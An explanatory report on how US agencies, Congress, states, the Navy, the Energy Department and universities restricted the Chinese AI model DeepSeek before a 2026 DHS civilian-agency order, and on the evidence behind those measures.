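# Government restrictions on DeepSeek before the 2026 US civilian-agency ban

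## What is DeepSeek, and in what ways can a government restrict it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models, software that answers questions and writes text or computer code in reply to typed requests. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang had also created High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, The Lobby News' summary of a bill in the US House of Representatives. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* describes the fund as DeepSeek's parent company. American legislators who wanted to restrict DeepSeek named the fund (as "High Flyer") in their legislation so that the restrictions would also cover a renamed or successor product.

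The company had published several models before it became widely known outside the field with R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a far lower reported cost. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States, according to the timeline in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025). The council, which advises that state's government, also blamed the release for a fall of more than $1 trillion in the market value of technology companies. It met on 29 January to discuss the app, and Tennessee blocked it the next day. Government restrictions therefore began before anyone had had much time to study the app.

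### How the technology reaches a user

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run without contacting DeepSeek. Its licence permits almost any use, including modification and resale. An office worker can therefore use the same model in several ways, and the worker's text ends up in a different place with each.

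The best-known way to use DeepSeek is through its phone app or website, which sends whatever the user types to the company's own servers in China, where the model runs. According to the Tennessee council, it also sends keystroke patterns and details about the device. Officials worried most about this way of using DeepSeek. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reasoned that Chinese national security law gives the state wide latitude to obtain data from domestic companies, so a civil servant's question could end up with Chinese intelligence (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

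With hosted weights, somebody other than DeepSeek, such as an American cloud company, a university or the agency itself, downloads the model and runs it. The user's text stays on that operator's machines, subject to the operator's own rules, and DeepSeek receives nothing. If the model runs on a laptop with no internet connection, the text never leaves the laptop. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) describes the models as widely available in the United States and mostly free. Using hosted weights removes the concern about Chinese servers, but there may still be concerns about the model itself, such as whether it writes insecure code or hides something harmful.

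A software vendor can also sell a derived product, such as a customer-service tool built on a DeepSeek model, under its own brand. If the vendor runs the weights itself, users' text goes to the vendor. If the tool instead calls DeepSeek's programming interface, a paid connection through which one program sends requests to another, the text goes to China, as it would from the app. The customer cannot see which method the vendor chose. In March 2025, the Tennessee council expected vendors to adopt the models because they were cheap. It advised the state to ask suppliers exactly how they process its data and to forbid DeepSeek-based models in contracts. It also wanted the state to add known variants of the models to its list of blocked software and update the list regularly, since anyone may alter the weights and publish the result under a new name.

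### The kinds of restriction

Advice to staff is the mildest measure. A public body tells its employees that a product is risky and asks them to avoid it, as Tennessee did in an email to state workers on 5 March 2025. Advice can be hard to distinguish from a ban. Reuters saw an email in which the US Commerce Department warned staff not to download or access DeepSeek's apps and websites, and The Daily Star reported the warning under the headline *US Commerce Department bans DeepSeek on government devices*.

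A government-device ban forbids the application on phones and computers that the public body owns, but not on an employee's private phone used at home. An executive can usually impose one without new legislation because employers already have power over their own equipment. Virginia's governor did so with the executive order *EO 46*, which applied to contractors as well as employees and gave anyone who already had the app until 12 February 2025 to delete it. A ban can extend further if the issuing body has authority over more than its own offices. Taiwan's order of 31 January 2025 covered critical infrastructure as well as all government entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*.

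In a network block, an organisation sets its equipment to refuse connections to DeepSeek's addresses. Unlike a device ban, which is a rule of conduct, a block stops employees who forget or disobey the rule, and it can also stop private phones on the office wireless network. Tennessee's block of 30 January 2025 covered both government devices and government networks. Virginia's order forbade the use of DeepSeek over state wireless networks, but a written prohibition does not by itself close a connection. Neither a network block nor a written prohibition does much about hosted weights. A request to an American cloud service that runs R1 goes to an American address, so a filter that looks for DeepSeek's servers will let it through.

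Purchasing bans and removal requirements target suppliers. American federal law provides for both under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which grew out of a 2017 DHS directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that "exclusion" bars agencies from buying a product, while "removal" requires them to replace what they already have. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), investigates a supplier and recommends action. The Director of National Intelligence then decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies. The Kaspersky directive is an early example of removing a product already in use. DHS's order on DeepSeek is an example of a purchasing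 ban, since it shuts the company out of the lists from which agencies buy. Such measures can cover derived products because they apply to what an agency buys and runs, regardless of brand.

The broadest measure is to withdraw an app from the public. The government then acts as a market regulator and needs a law that binds private companies. The US Congress passed such a law in 2024 against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, making it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner gave up control. Nover reported in *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* that Italy, an early case, barred the DeepSeek app nationwide on privacy grounds at the end of January 2025. Even a nationwide ban on the app cannot remove model weights that people have already copied onto their own computers.

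### The TikTok ban as a model

Many officials who faced DeepSeek in early 2025 had a recent precedent. In December 2022 Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act as part of a large spending package. Dozens of states had already restricted the app on their devices, as Defense One (2023) noted, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State had their own bans, according to Good Morning America. The short Act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and administration, to write rules for removing TikTok from federal technology.

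*"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), issued by OMB's director on 27 February 2023, set out rules for network traffic and contracts as well as devices. Agencies had 30 days to find and remove the app, prevent new installations and block internet traffic to it. Within 90 days they had to stop using contracts that might require TikTok, or amend them, and after 120 days relevant new invitations to bid had to include the prohibition. The ban covered a contractor's equipment if the contract required its use, but not if the contractor acquired it incidentally. Agency heads could grant exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, each for a year at most and never for a whole agency.

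Compliance with the TikTok ban was less complete than its deadlines suggest. In December 2023, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters reviewed compliance at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) reports that about 900 employees in the agency's criminal investigation arm could still open TikTok on their computers. The inspector general also recommended blocking the app on more than 2,800 of that arm's mobile devices, but the agency's management refused. An emailed warning probably leaves more gaps, since even a year-old Act of Congress with written deadlines left these.

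Early restrictions on DeepSeek came in much the same order as those on TikTok, with individual agencies and states acting before Congress. By mid-February 2025 the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had acted, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The clearest borrowing from the TikTok restrictions is in a bill that two House members, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood, introduced in early February. Its title copies that of the TikTok act, and so does some of its wording. The TikTok act covers TikTok and "any successor application or service developed or provided by ByteDance Limited", TikTok's Chinese owner, or by an entity that ByteDance owns. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* has the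 same phrase with High Flyer in place of ByteDance.

The TikTok template suits the DeepSeek app well, since the fear in both cases was that federal data would flow to a Chinese company and from there to the Chinese state. It suits open weights badly because anyone can download R1 and run it without DeepSeek, whereas nobody could run TikTok without ByteDance. It is unclear whether "the DeepSeek application" includes a copy of R1 on an American company's servers. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American operation to a joint venture with majority-American ownership, keeping 19.9 percent. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then concluded, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), that the ban no longer applied. It reasoned that Congress had targeted software through which ByteDance could obtain federal data, so the Act would never have covered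 a lookalike app from an unconnected developer. Someone who read the DeepSeek bill in the same way could argue that it doesn't cover American-hosted weights, although the word "developed" supports the opposite reading, because DeepSeek developed them.

OMB's current director, Vought (2026), withdrew the TikTok guidance on 10 August 2026 in *Rescission of M-23-13* and told agencies that TikTok may be used on government devices. In the 2023 guidance, Young had also instructed any agency that saw a substantial supply-chain risk in another application to send its information to the FASC, the council whose recommendation preceded the DHS order on DeepSeek.

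### Where the story ends

This section covers measures up to that order. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it under FASCSA with a release date of 24 July 2026, and DHS published it on 20 October 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both give 24 July as the original release date, and the Associated Press also places the order in late July. The order requires federal civilian agencies, meaning executive-branch agencies outside defence and intelligence, to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, along with other companies' products built on them. Before that, no general rule applied to these agencies, and each decided for itself.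 The Commerce Department, for example, had banned DeepSeek on its devices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

### Timeline

- **December 2022:** Congress passes the No TikTok on Government Devices Act.
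- **July 2023:** Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **27 January 2025:** The DeepSeek app reaches the top of the US download charts.
- **30 January 2025:** Tennessee blocks DeepSeek on state devices and networks.
- **End of January 2025:** Italy bars the app nationwide, and Taiwan bars DeepSeek from government bodies and critical infrastructure.
- **Early February 2025:** Gottheimer and LaHood introduce the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.
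- **February 2025:** South Korea restricts DeepSeek on government computers.
- **December 2025:** Congress passes a defence act that restricts DeepSeek in national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military or classified work.
- **24 July 2026:** DHS orders federal civilian agencies to exclude and remove DeepSeek.
- **20 October 2026:** DHS publishes the order in the Federal Register.

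## Did the US Navy ban DeepSeek in January 2025?

On 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out and six days before Tennessee's block, an internal US Navy email told its recipients not to use DeepSeek. CNBC obtained the email and reported it as a ban on 28 January, but the Navy disputed that description the next day. Whether the Navy banned DeepSeek depends on that email and on an older policy memo, which the Navy's chief technology official wrote two months after DeepSeek was founded.

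### The email

Newsio's *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’* (2025), a reprint of CNBC's report, quotes the email. The sender told "shipmates" not to download, install or use DeepSeek "in any capacity", for work or personal use, citing "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". The sender was passing on an advisory from the cyber workforce manager of a division of the Naval Air Warfare Center, which develops and tests naval aircraft and weapons. A cyber workforce manager usually oversees the training and qualifications of computer staff, and doesn't make policy for the whole Navy.

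CNBC inferred that the email had gone to all hands because the sender used a distribution list called OpNav, which CNBC expanded as "Operational Navy". OPNAV usually means the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's headquarters staff, so the list's name is poor evidence that every sailor received the message. TechSpot (2025) reported that a Navy official told Business Insider the email went to fewer than 40 people, who then circulated it more widely. The official had an interest in playing down the email, but CNBC had no other evidence of a larger audience.

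Commander Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American military, on 29 January that people had misread the email as a specific ban. He said it was meant to remind sailors that they may not use any "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems", with DeepSeek as the latest example. A second spokesperson, Lieutenant Commander Lauren Chatmas, told Bloomberg much the same. Before the headlines appeared, the Navy's spokesperson had already told CNBC that the email referred to the Navy's general policy on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

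Still, the explanation doesn't account for everything in the email. The general policy applied to American and Chinese products alike, so a reminder of it didn't need to mention the model's origin. The Navy also described its standing guidance as a rule about "official work", but the email covered personal use too. Probably a security specialist was worried about a new Chinese model and wrote a broader warning than the policy supported, and the press office then described it in the policy's narrower terms.

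### The memo of September 2023

Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, wrote the policy. *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a later Marine Corps notice, gives its date as 6 September 2023. According to Federal News Network, Rathbun's main worry was that language models save every prompt. A sailor who pastes a maintenance report into a public chatbot, for example, leaves a copy with the company that runs it. Rathbun warned that sensitive or classified information could be released unintentionally this way.

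The memo was milder than Hawkins's summary of it. Rathbun named three commercial products, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA, and wrote that such models "are not recommended for operational use cases" until the Navy had investigated their security and approved them for controlled environments. Most of the other instructions were about using the models carefully, which would make little sense if the Navy had forbidden all use. Staff had to check a model's answers for invented facts, check whether its sources were credible and watch for intellectual property problems. They also had to review any code it wrote and test it away from working systems before using it. The strictest limits were on information. Existing rules on sensitive information, and on the proper use of material cleared for public release, also applied to chatbots. Rathbun made the leaders of each organisation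 accountable for violations, and promised rules and access to language models through Jupiter, the Navy's own data platform.

The Space Force went further that same month. Rathbun had advised against operational use and told staff how to check the results, but on 29 September 2023 the Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, ordered staff to pause their use of generative AI. The pause affected at least 500 users, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Federal News Network reported that the ban covered even work based only on publicly accessible information.

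The Navy's spokespeople probably used "open-source" to mean open to the public. Of the three products that Rathbun named, only LLaMA had weights that outsiders could download. A literal ban on open-source systems would not have covered ChatGPT, but a Navy official told Business Insider that the same guidance applied to it.

The published accounts of the memo contain nothing about what sailors do off duty. A commander can restrict service members' private conduct for a military reason, but only by giving an order, and advice about operational use is not such an order. A sailor who asked DeepSeek for a recipe on a private phone at home would have ignored the memo's advice without breaking any rule in it.

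### How far the word "ban" is right

"Ban" fairly describes the email's instruction to its recipients, because the sender called it "imperative" that they not use DeepSeek at all. The word is much less accurate for the Navy as a whole. If Hawkins stated the standing rule correctly, sailors could not use DeepSeek or ChatGPT for official work. If Rathbun's own wording governed, DeepSeek was one of many unapproved tools that the Navy advised against. Either way, the Navy did not issue a service-wide order against DeepSeek in particular. The email also did not provide any technical means of enforcement or set a date for deleting the app, as Virginia's governor did a few weeks later.

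Some accounts nevertheless described the Navy's warning about the model as a ban. A security assessment by the State of Tennessee's advisory council listed the Navy among bodies that had banned DeepSeek on government devices. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) still reported in March 2026 that the Navy had banned DeepSeek. FedScoop wrote more loosely that the Navy had taken action to prevent its use. A letter of 10 February 2025 from Budd (2025) and three other US senators came closest to the Navy's own account, describing its step as "guidance against using open-source AI systems for official work".

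### The Pentagon's network block

A few days after the email, the Defense Department as a whole moved to block DeepSeek's website. The fullest account is The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Department employees had used their work computers to connect to DeepSeek's servers in China and use its chatbot for at least two days, and officials had raised concerns. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, acted late on Tuesday 28 January.

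On Wednesday the block stopped some employees, who saw a "Website Blocked" notice citing operational reasons, while others could still open DeepSeek. The Pentagon's technicians were still working out how many people had used it through a web browser. Bloomberg relied on two anonymous sources and on correspondence its reporters had seen, and DISA did not reply to a request for comment. The senators' letter repeats the story but cites Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation.

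Once it worked, DISA's filter could stop people who had never received the Navy's email and had only the 2023 guidance to follow. But the email also covered uses that the filter could not block. Its sender had forbidden the DeepSeek model "in any capacity", which on its face includes a copy running on a laptop or on an American company's servers.

Both of those other routes were already in use. One of Bloomberg's sources said military personnel had started downloading an earlier DeepSeek release to their workstations in the autumn of 2024. Security teams did not object because they had not realised the code came from a Chinese company. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, some of the military services began to search individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots and remove it. These searches were closer to the removal DHS ordered in 2026 than anything in the Navy's email, though Bloomberg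 did not report which services took part or how much code they found.

Meanwhile, thousands of Defense Department staff were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised software platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to Nicolas Chaillan, its founder and chief executive, who had a commercial reason to overstate the number. Even if the number was much smaller, the department was blocking DeepSeek's website while staff used its models through an approved supplier. That is consistent if the danger lies in sending text to China, but if it lies in the model itself, as the email's reference to "origin and usage" could suggest, the block left much of the problem in place. A sailor who used DeepSeek on Ask Sage would have disobeyed the email as written, but perhaps not the 2023 memo, since Rathbun had left open the use of tools that passed a security review.

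Senators Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville, all Republicans, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote about the episode to Leslie Beavers, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer. They asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether the department had deleted the app from all its devices, and whether DISA thought anyone could have extracted sensitive information. They also asked what the department had done to limit its devices to applications with "a justified and approved need". Under such a system, staff can install only approved apps, so security teams need not spot each new foreign app in time. The senators suspected a wider problem because the department's inspector general had already reported in 2023 on staff use of mobile applications. They asked for answers by 4 March.

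### The other services

The senators also asked what guidance the other services had given. At the end of January 2025, little of it named DeepSeek. An Air Force spokesperson told Bloomberg that the service had no guidance specific to DeepSeek, but already required approval before anyone put sensitive information into a commercial AI system. Some service members were discussing new policies that would explicitly ban Chinese models.

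The Army was more permissive before DeepSeek became an issue. In June 2024 its chief information officer warned that generative AI tools posed particular difficulties with privacy, security and control over their output, but discouraged commands from banning them outright and asked each to develop its own way of governing them. U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) also calls for testing in a controlled environment and for using existing models and other cheaper options where practical. A free model like R1 might have appealed under that advice, although it would still have had to pass the tests. The Marine Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy, issued its own instructions only weeks before R1 was released. U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*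 (2024) covers generative AI in general and introduces it as a source of "unique and exciting opportunities".

General rules of this kind continued after the Pentagon's block. In June 2025 the Coast Guard, a military service in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), stopped its members from using commercial generative AI tools for work. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, explained that the change followed a new DHS policy and that members could use three federal tools instead. The rule would keep DeepSeek's app out of Coast Guard work, but it also excluded ChatGPT. A rule about DeepSeek for the whole Defense Department came only with section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

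Rathbun's memo remained in use throughout. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the force signed on 21 January, still lists it as a reference. By then staff had an approved alternative, which they had mostly lacked when R1 appeared. The Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a secure platform that at first offered tools from Google and xAI and later added ChatGPT. The Navy set 30 April 2026 as the date for moving to it, according to CDO Magazine.

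## Which civilian agencies and congressional offices restricted DeepSeek on their own?

Before the 2026 order, civilian agencies blocked models like DeepSeek at "their own discretion", as Johnson put it. At least six agencies and both houses of Congress kept DeepSeek off their systems in some way. They published very little about it. Most of what outsiders know comes from internal messages that reporters obtained and from officials who answered reporters' questions months later.

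### The House and the Senate

By 30 January 2025, the chief administrative officer (CAO) of the House of Representatives had sent congressional offices a notice about DeepSeek. The notice applied only to the House, although the headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which broke the story, was that Congress had banned staff use. Report's *Axios* (2025), a summary by an Azerbaijani news agency, quotes the notice, which called DeepSeek "under review by the CAO" and "currently unauthorized for official House use". This wording was provisional and did not cover what staff did in their own time. Staff could not install DeepSeek on any House phone, computer or tablet, and the CAO had already restricted how it worked on those devices.

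Under the notice, a device with DeepSeek installed would also have restricted access to House computer systems until someone uninstalled the software, according to Richman (2025) in *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek*.

The CAO's stated reason was that attackers were already using DeepSeek to deliver malicious software. China may have mattered less to the decision than the headlines implied, because the same office had restricted American AI products before. In 2023 it allowed only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for certain tasks. In April 2024 it told staff not to use Microsoft's Copilot. That August it also began blocking apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

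The Senate restricted DeepSeek on 10 February. Axios' *DeepSeek banned on Senate devices* (2025) quotes a bulletin announcing that the chamber's chief information officer had blocked DeepSeek "on the Senate network and mobile devices". Axios described this as a block on all Senate devices, but the quoted words don't clearly cover a Senate laptop on a home internet connection. The Senate was concerned about how DeepSeek handles data. According to the bulletin, it stores users' passwords and dates of birth on servers abroad and keeps the data of people who have left the service. The bulletin went to chiefs of staff, system administrators, schedulers and other office managers.

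### NASA and the Commerce Department

In a memo to all personnel on 31 January 2025, NASA's chief artificial intelligence officer said DeepSeek's products and services were "not authorized for use with NASA's data and information" (CNBC, *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek*, 2025). Staff could not use them on government-issued devices or reach them through NASA's network connections. The agency's Security Operations Center had already blocked access.

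The part about data extends the rule beyond NASA's own equipment. An engineer who pasted test results into DeepSeek on a private phone would break the rule, but not a ban limited to NASA devices. The memo cited security and privacy concerns because DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States". That reason does not apply to downloaded model weights, but the rule may still cover them because they are arguably among DeepSeek's "products".

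The Commerce Department's measure became public in March, when Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, reported on a message to staff that Reuters had seen. The sender warned staff against using DeepSeek's apps and websites and wrote that access to it was "broadly prohibited on all GFE" (government-furnished equipment). This was a ban rather than advice, although "broadly" suggests exceptions that nobody has described publicly.

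The ban's reach within the department is less certain. Freifeld's sources said Commerce bureaus had told their staff about it "in recent weeks", which suggests several separate emails rather than one departmental order. The department did not reply to Reuters but later confirmed to FedScoop that it had blocked DeepSeek, according to Johnson. Reuters could not determine how widespread similar bans were across the rest of the government.

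### Agriculture, Transportation and the Treasury

The fullest survey of the other agencies is FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, from late June 2025. The Agriculture Department told FedScoop that it had blocked DeepSeek since 28 January through a Microsoft security service that rates websites and online applications by risk. The department uses the same ratings to block other public AI sites, and may therefore never have assessed DeepSeek itself.

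The Transportation Department formally blocked DeepSeek on 30 January. An official there said technicians had some trouble at first blocking all of its web addresses, a common weakness of network blocks. According to a former official, the Treasury did not need to ban DeepSeek by name because its existing controls on technology suppliers would already have prevented the use of DeepSeek. The official gave no record of the controls stopping anyone.

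FedScoop reported nothing about the State Department, Veterans Affairs or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and none of the three is known to have published a rule on DeepSeek before the 2026 order. DHS did have a general policy, which led the Coast Guard to move away from commercial AI tools in June 2025. The Justice Department declined to comment to FedScoop, and several other large agencies did not respond. They may have had internal rules like the Commerce Department's, which became public only because someone showed Reuters an email.

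### How much did civilian staff use DeepSeek?

There is little evidence of DeepSeek use. The best-known case, which comes from the same FedScoop article, is an attempt by someone at the Agriculture Department to open DeepSeek. The department's spokesperson confirmed one attempt since January, which the block had stopped, but did not give the date or the person's job or purpose. Because the connection failed, the case is evidence of interest in DeepSeek but not of federal data reaching China.

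One attempt in about five months is a very low count for a department with tens of thousands of employees, but it is incomplete. The department did not say whether anyone had tried before 28 January, eight days after R1's release. Curiosity was greatest in those eight days, and Pentagon staff used the chatbot on work computers during that time. The filter also can't record use on private phones or use of American-hosted weights.

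When DeepSeek first became prominent, the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using it. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that the review was very informal and that nothing significant came of it. Another FedScoop source had received nothing from the office about DeepSeek. Such an informal review could easily miss a few employees using DeepSeek in a browser, so it is only weak evidence that use was low.

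### The Energy Department's rule and how it reached universities

The Department of Energy's restrictions extended furthest because it pays other organisations to do much of its research. A former official told FedScoop that the department blocked DeepSeek as soon as it came out in January 2025. On 28 March, the department's chief information officer sent a memo to its other chief information officers. According to a spokesperson, the memo barred "DeepSeek and its products" from the department's equipment and from personal devices used to reach any of its networks. Staff had to report violations to their local security chief. The memo allowed conditional exceptions for AI research and development at the national laboratories.

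Contractors run most of those laboratories, so the department applied the rule through its contracts. On 17 April it directed Battelle Energy Alliance, which operates Idaho National Laboratory, to carry out the memo. On 30 April the company's acquisition manager extended the rule, effective immediately, to every subcontractor and their own subcontractors in a letter titled *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (Wilcox, 2025). They had to report any DeepSeek product that was or had been on the department's equipment, or on any device with access to its network. Wilcox wrote that personal use on other devices was outside the department's purview. George Mason University's office for externally funded research posted the letter on its website.

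The University of Idaho, a separate institution from the laboratory, acted on 7 August, more than four months after the department's memo. Its technology office had previously told people to limit their use of DeepSeek outside approved research but had not blocked it. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, chief information officer Dan Ewart and vice president for research Chris Nomura (2025) told employees to stop using DeepSeek immediately, delete any downloaded copies and pass the instruction on to colleagues who might be using it. The university blocked DeepSeek's website and API on its networks, and blocked DeepSeek on the computers it manages.

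Ewart and Nomura described the federal rule more broadly than the department's spokesperson had. They wrote that it covered equipment bought with Energy Department funds and anything connected to a department network "either directly or indirectly", and that it prohibited DeepSeek's downloadable "open weights" models. The March memo's term "products" may have covered all this, or the department may have issued stricter guidance later. *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025), in the student newspaper The Argonaut, refers to "updated guidelines".

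The university's ban went further than the federal rule as the university had described it. The department's conditions covered its own devices, equipment it had paid for and machines connected to its networks, but the university applied its ban to all employees, including those in departments with no federal energy money. A single rule for the whole campus is easier to enforce than checking who paid for each laptop, and a mistake could be expensive. Ewart told the Argonaut that the university had to follow the department's rules to remain eligible for its funds.

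Ewart also argued that information typed into the online model "becomes part of that model" and that the university loses control of it. The first claim is too strong, because the information doesn't become part of the model unless the company later trains on it. The university does lose control of the information, but only when people use the online service, so the main argument for banning downloaded weights at Idaho was keeping the university eligible for grants.

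The ban changed what people could do. Ewart said a number of employees had used DeepSeek models in different ways before August, which is better evidence of actual use than any federal civilian agency has given. The university's information security office considers exception requests case by case.

Washington University in St. Louis treated downloaded model weights differently. *Specific guidance on the use of generative AI*, an undated message to the university, called DeepSeek unsafe for non-public university information but distinguished the public version from copies that researchers run locally. University staff could not vouch for the safety of local copies and promised to keep evaluating them. A researcher there could plausibly have kept using R1 on a laboratory server when one in Idaho had to delete it.

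### The powers behind these decisions

Existing law already let agencies take these steps. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and computer systems, and the agency's chief information officer handles most of the work. Before a system goes into use, a designated official normally has to review its security and sign an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk. An agency can therefore keep a product out by never approving it, which is roughly what the former Treasury official described.

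Officials well below the head of an agency make many of these decisions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved that December, makes the security chiefs or authorising officials of each office, site and laboratory responsible for complying with FISMA. If an open-source model falls outside the government's approval scheme for cloud services, one of them must approve an equally rigorous security assessment. The policy does not name DeepSeek, and it exempts basic and applied research and, unless otherwise stated, organisations that receive the department's financial assistance. The guidance on DeepSeek, at least as Idaho understood it, was therefore stricter towards universities than the department's general AI policy.

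FISMA does not cover Congress. The House and the Senate run their own computer systems, and their officers acted on each chamber's authority. The DHS order applies only to executive agencies, so the decisions of early 2025 still govern congressional staff's use of DeepSeek.

### What this left uneven

These powers cover only an agency's own systems and contracts. Even among the agencies and congressional offices that restricted DeepSeek, the rules for employees differed, most of all on personal devices.

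| Body | Date | What the measure covered | Personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 28 January 2025 | Access to DeepSeek, blocked along with other public AI sites | Not known |
| House | By 30 January 2025 | Official use, and installation on House devices | Only for official use |
| Transportation | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's web addresses | Not known |
| NASA | 31 January 2025 | NASA's data, devices and networks | If NASA data is involved |
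| Senate | 10 February 2025 | The Senate network and mobile devices | If on the Senate network |
| Commerce | Reported March 2025 | Apps and websites on government equipment | Not covered |
| Energy | January 2025, memo of 28 March | DeepSeek and its products on the department's equipment | If used to reach a department network |

In a letter of 21 February 2025, released as *Chairman Cotton to Director Vought* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton urged OMB's director, Russell Vought, to issue a single rule forbidding agencies to use DeepSeek or any other AI tool developed in China. Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also asked for copies of any guidance OMB had already circulated on AI from adversary countries, and apparently did not know whether any existed.

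A former government official with knowledge of the issue told FedScoop that a formal ban might bring some benefit, but that agencies had already restricted the technology and staff who did use it may have had good reasons. The official thought Congress would do more good by giving federal workers better AI tools, so they wouldn't need DeepSeek. That is a fair point about the app, which the agencies known to have acted had mostly blocked within two weeks of R1's release, but it is weaker for software that agencies buy. The Treasury and Energy departments had their own ways of checking suppliers, but no common purchasing rule existed, so a vendor whose DeepSeek-based product failed one department's checks could still offer it to another.

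## What evidence stood behind the restrictions, and how strong was it?

Many of the first restrictions came before the studies that officials later cited for them. The Agriculture Department and the Pentagon blocked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The security company Wiz published its findings the next day, Cisco on 31 January, Feroot on 5 February and NowSecure on 6 February. A House committee reported in April, and the US government published its own tests only at the end of September. In late January officials could rely on little besides DeepSeek's privacy policy, their distrust of the Chinese state and the example of TikTok.

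The evidence was enough to justify a precaution, since an employer doesn't need proof of harm to keep an unfamiliar product off its computers, but it didn't establish that DeepSeek was dangerous, or in what way. Officials claimed that users' data goes to China, that the Chinese state can obtain it there, that the app is insecure, and that the model itself is unsafe or may hide malicious behaviour. The evidence that data goes to China is very strong, but there is little evidence that the model hides anything malicious.

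Other accusations concern how DeepSeek made its models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) contends that the company appears to have used stolen American technology. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers on a huge scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). If true, this is serious for the American developers, but it does not make the product more dangerous to a civil servant who uses it.

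### Where users' data goes

The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's own privacy policies. In the version of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) told users that it stores their information on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account and may use it to train its models. In the version of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) said more explicitly that it "directly" collects, processes and stores personal data in China.

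Officials could probably have read in DeepSeek's privacy policy in January 2025 that it stored data in China, although the sources conflict. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the December 2024 policy did not state where data was stored. But *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025), an Associated Press report of 5 February, says DeepSeek had acknowledged in its policy that it used servers in China. DeepSeek issued the new version of the policy nine days after that report. Firstpost's *DeepSeek's AI app is sending user data, chats, all uploaded files*, which summarises Wired's early reading of the policy, also gives China as the storage location.

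DeepSeek's policy does not cover apps that other developers build on its paid platform, and DeepSeek leaves it to those developers to tell their users what happens to the data. Someone who uses such an app at work therefore can't find out from the policy where the text they enter goes.

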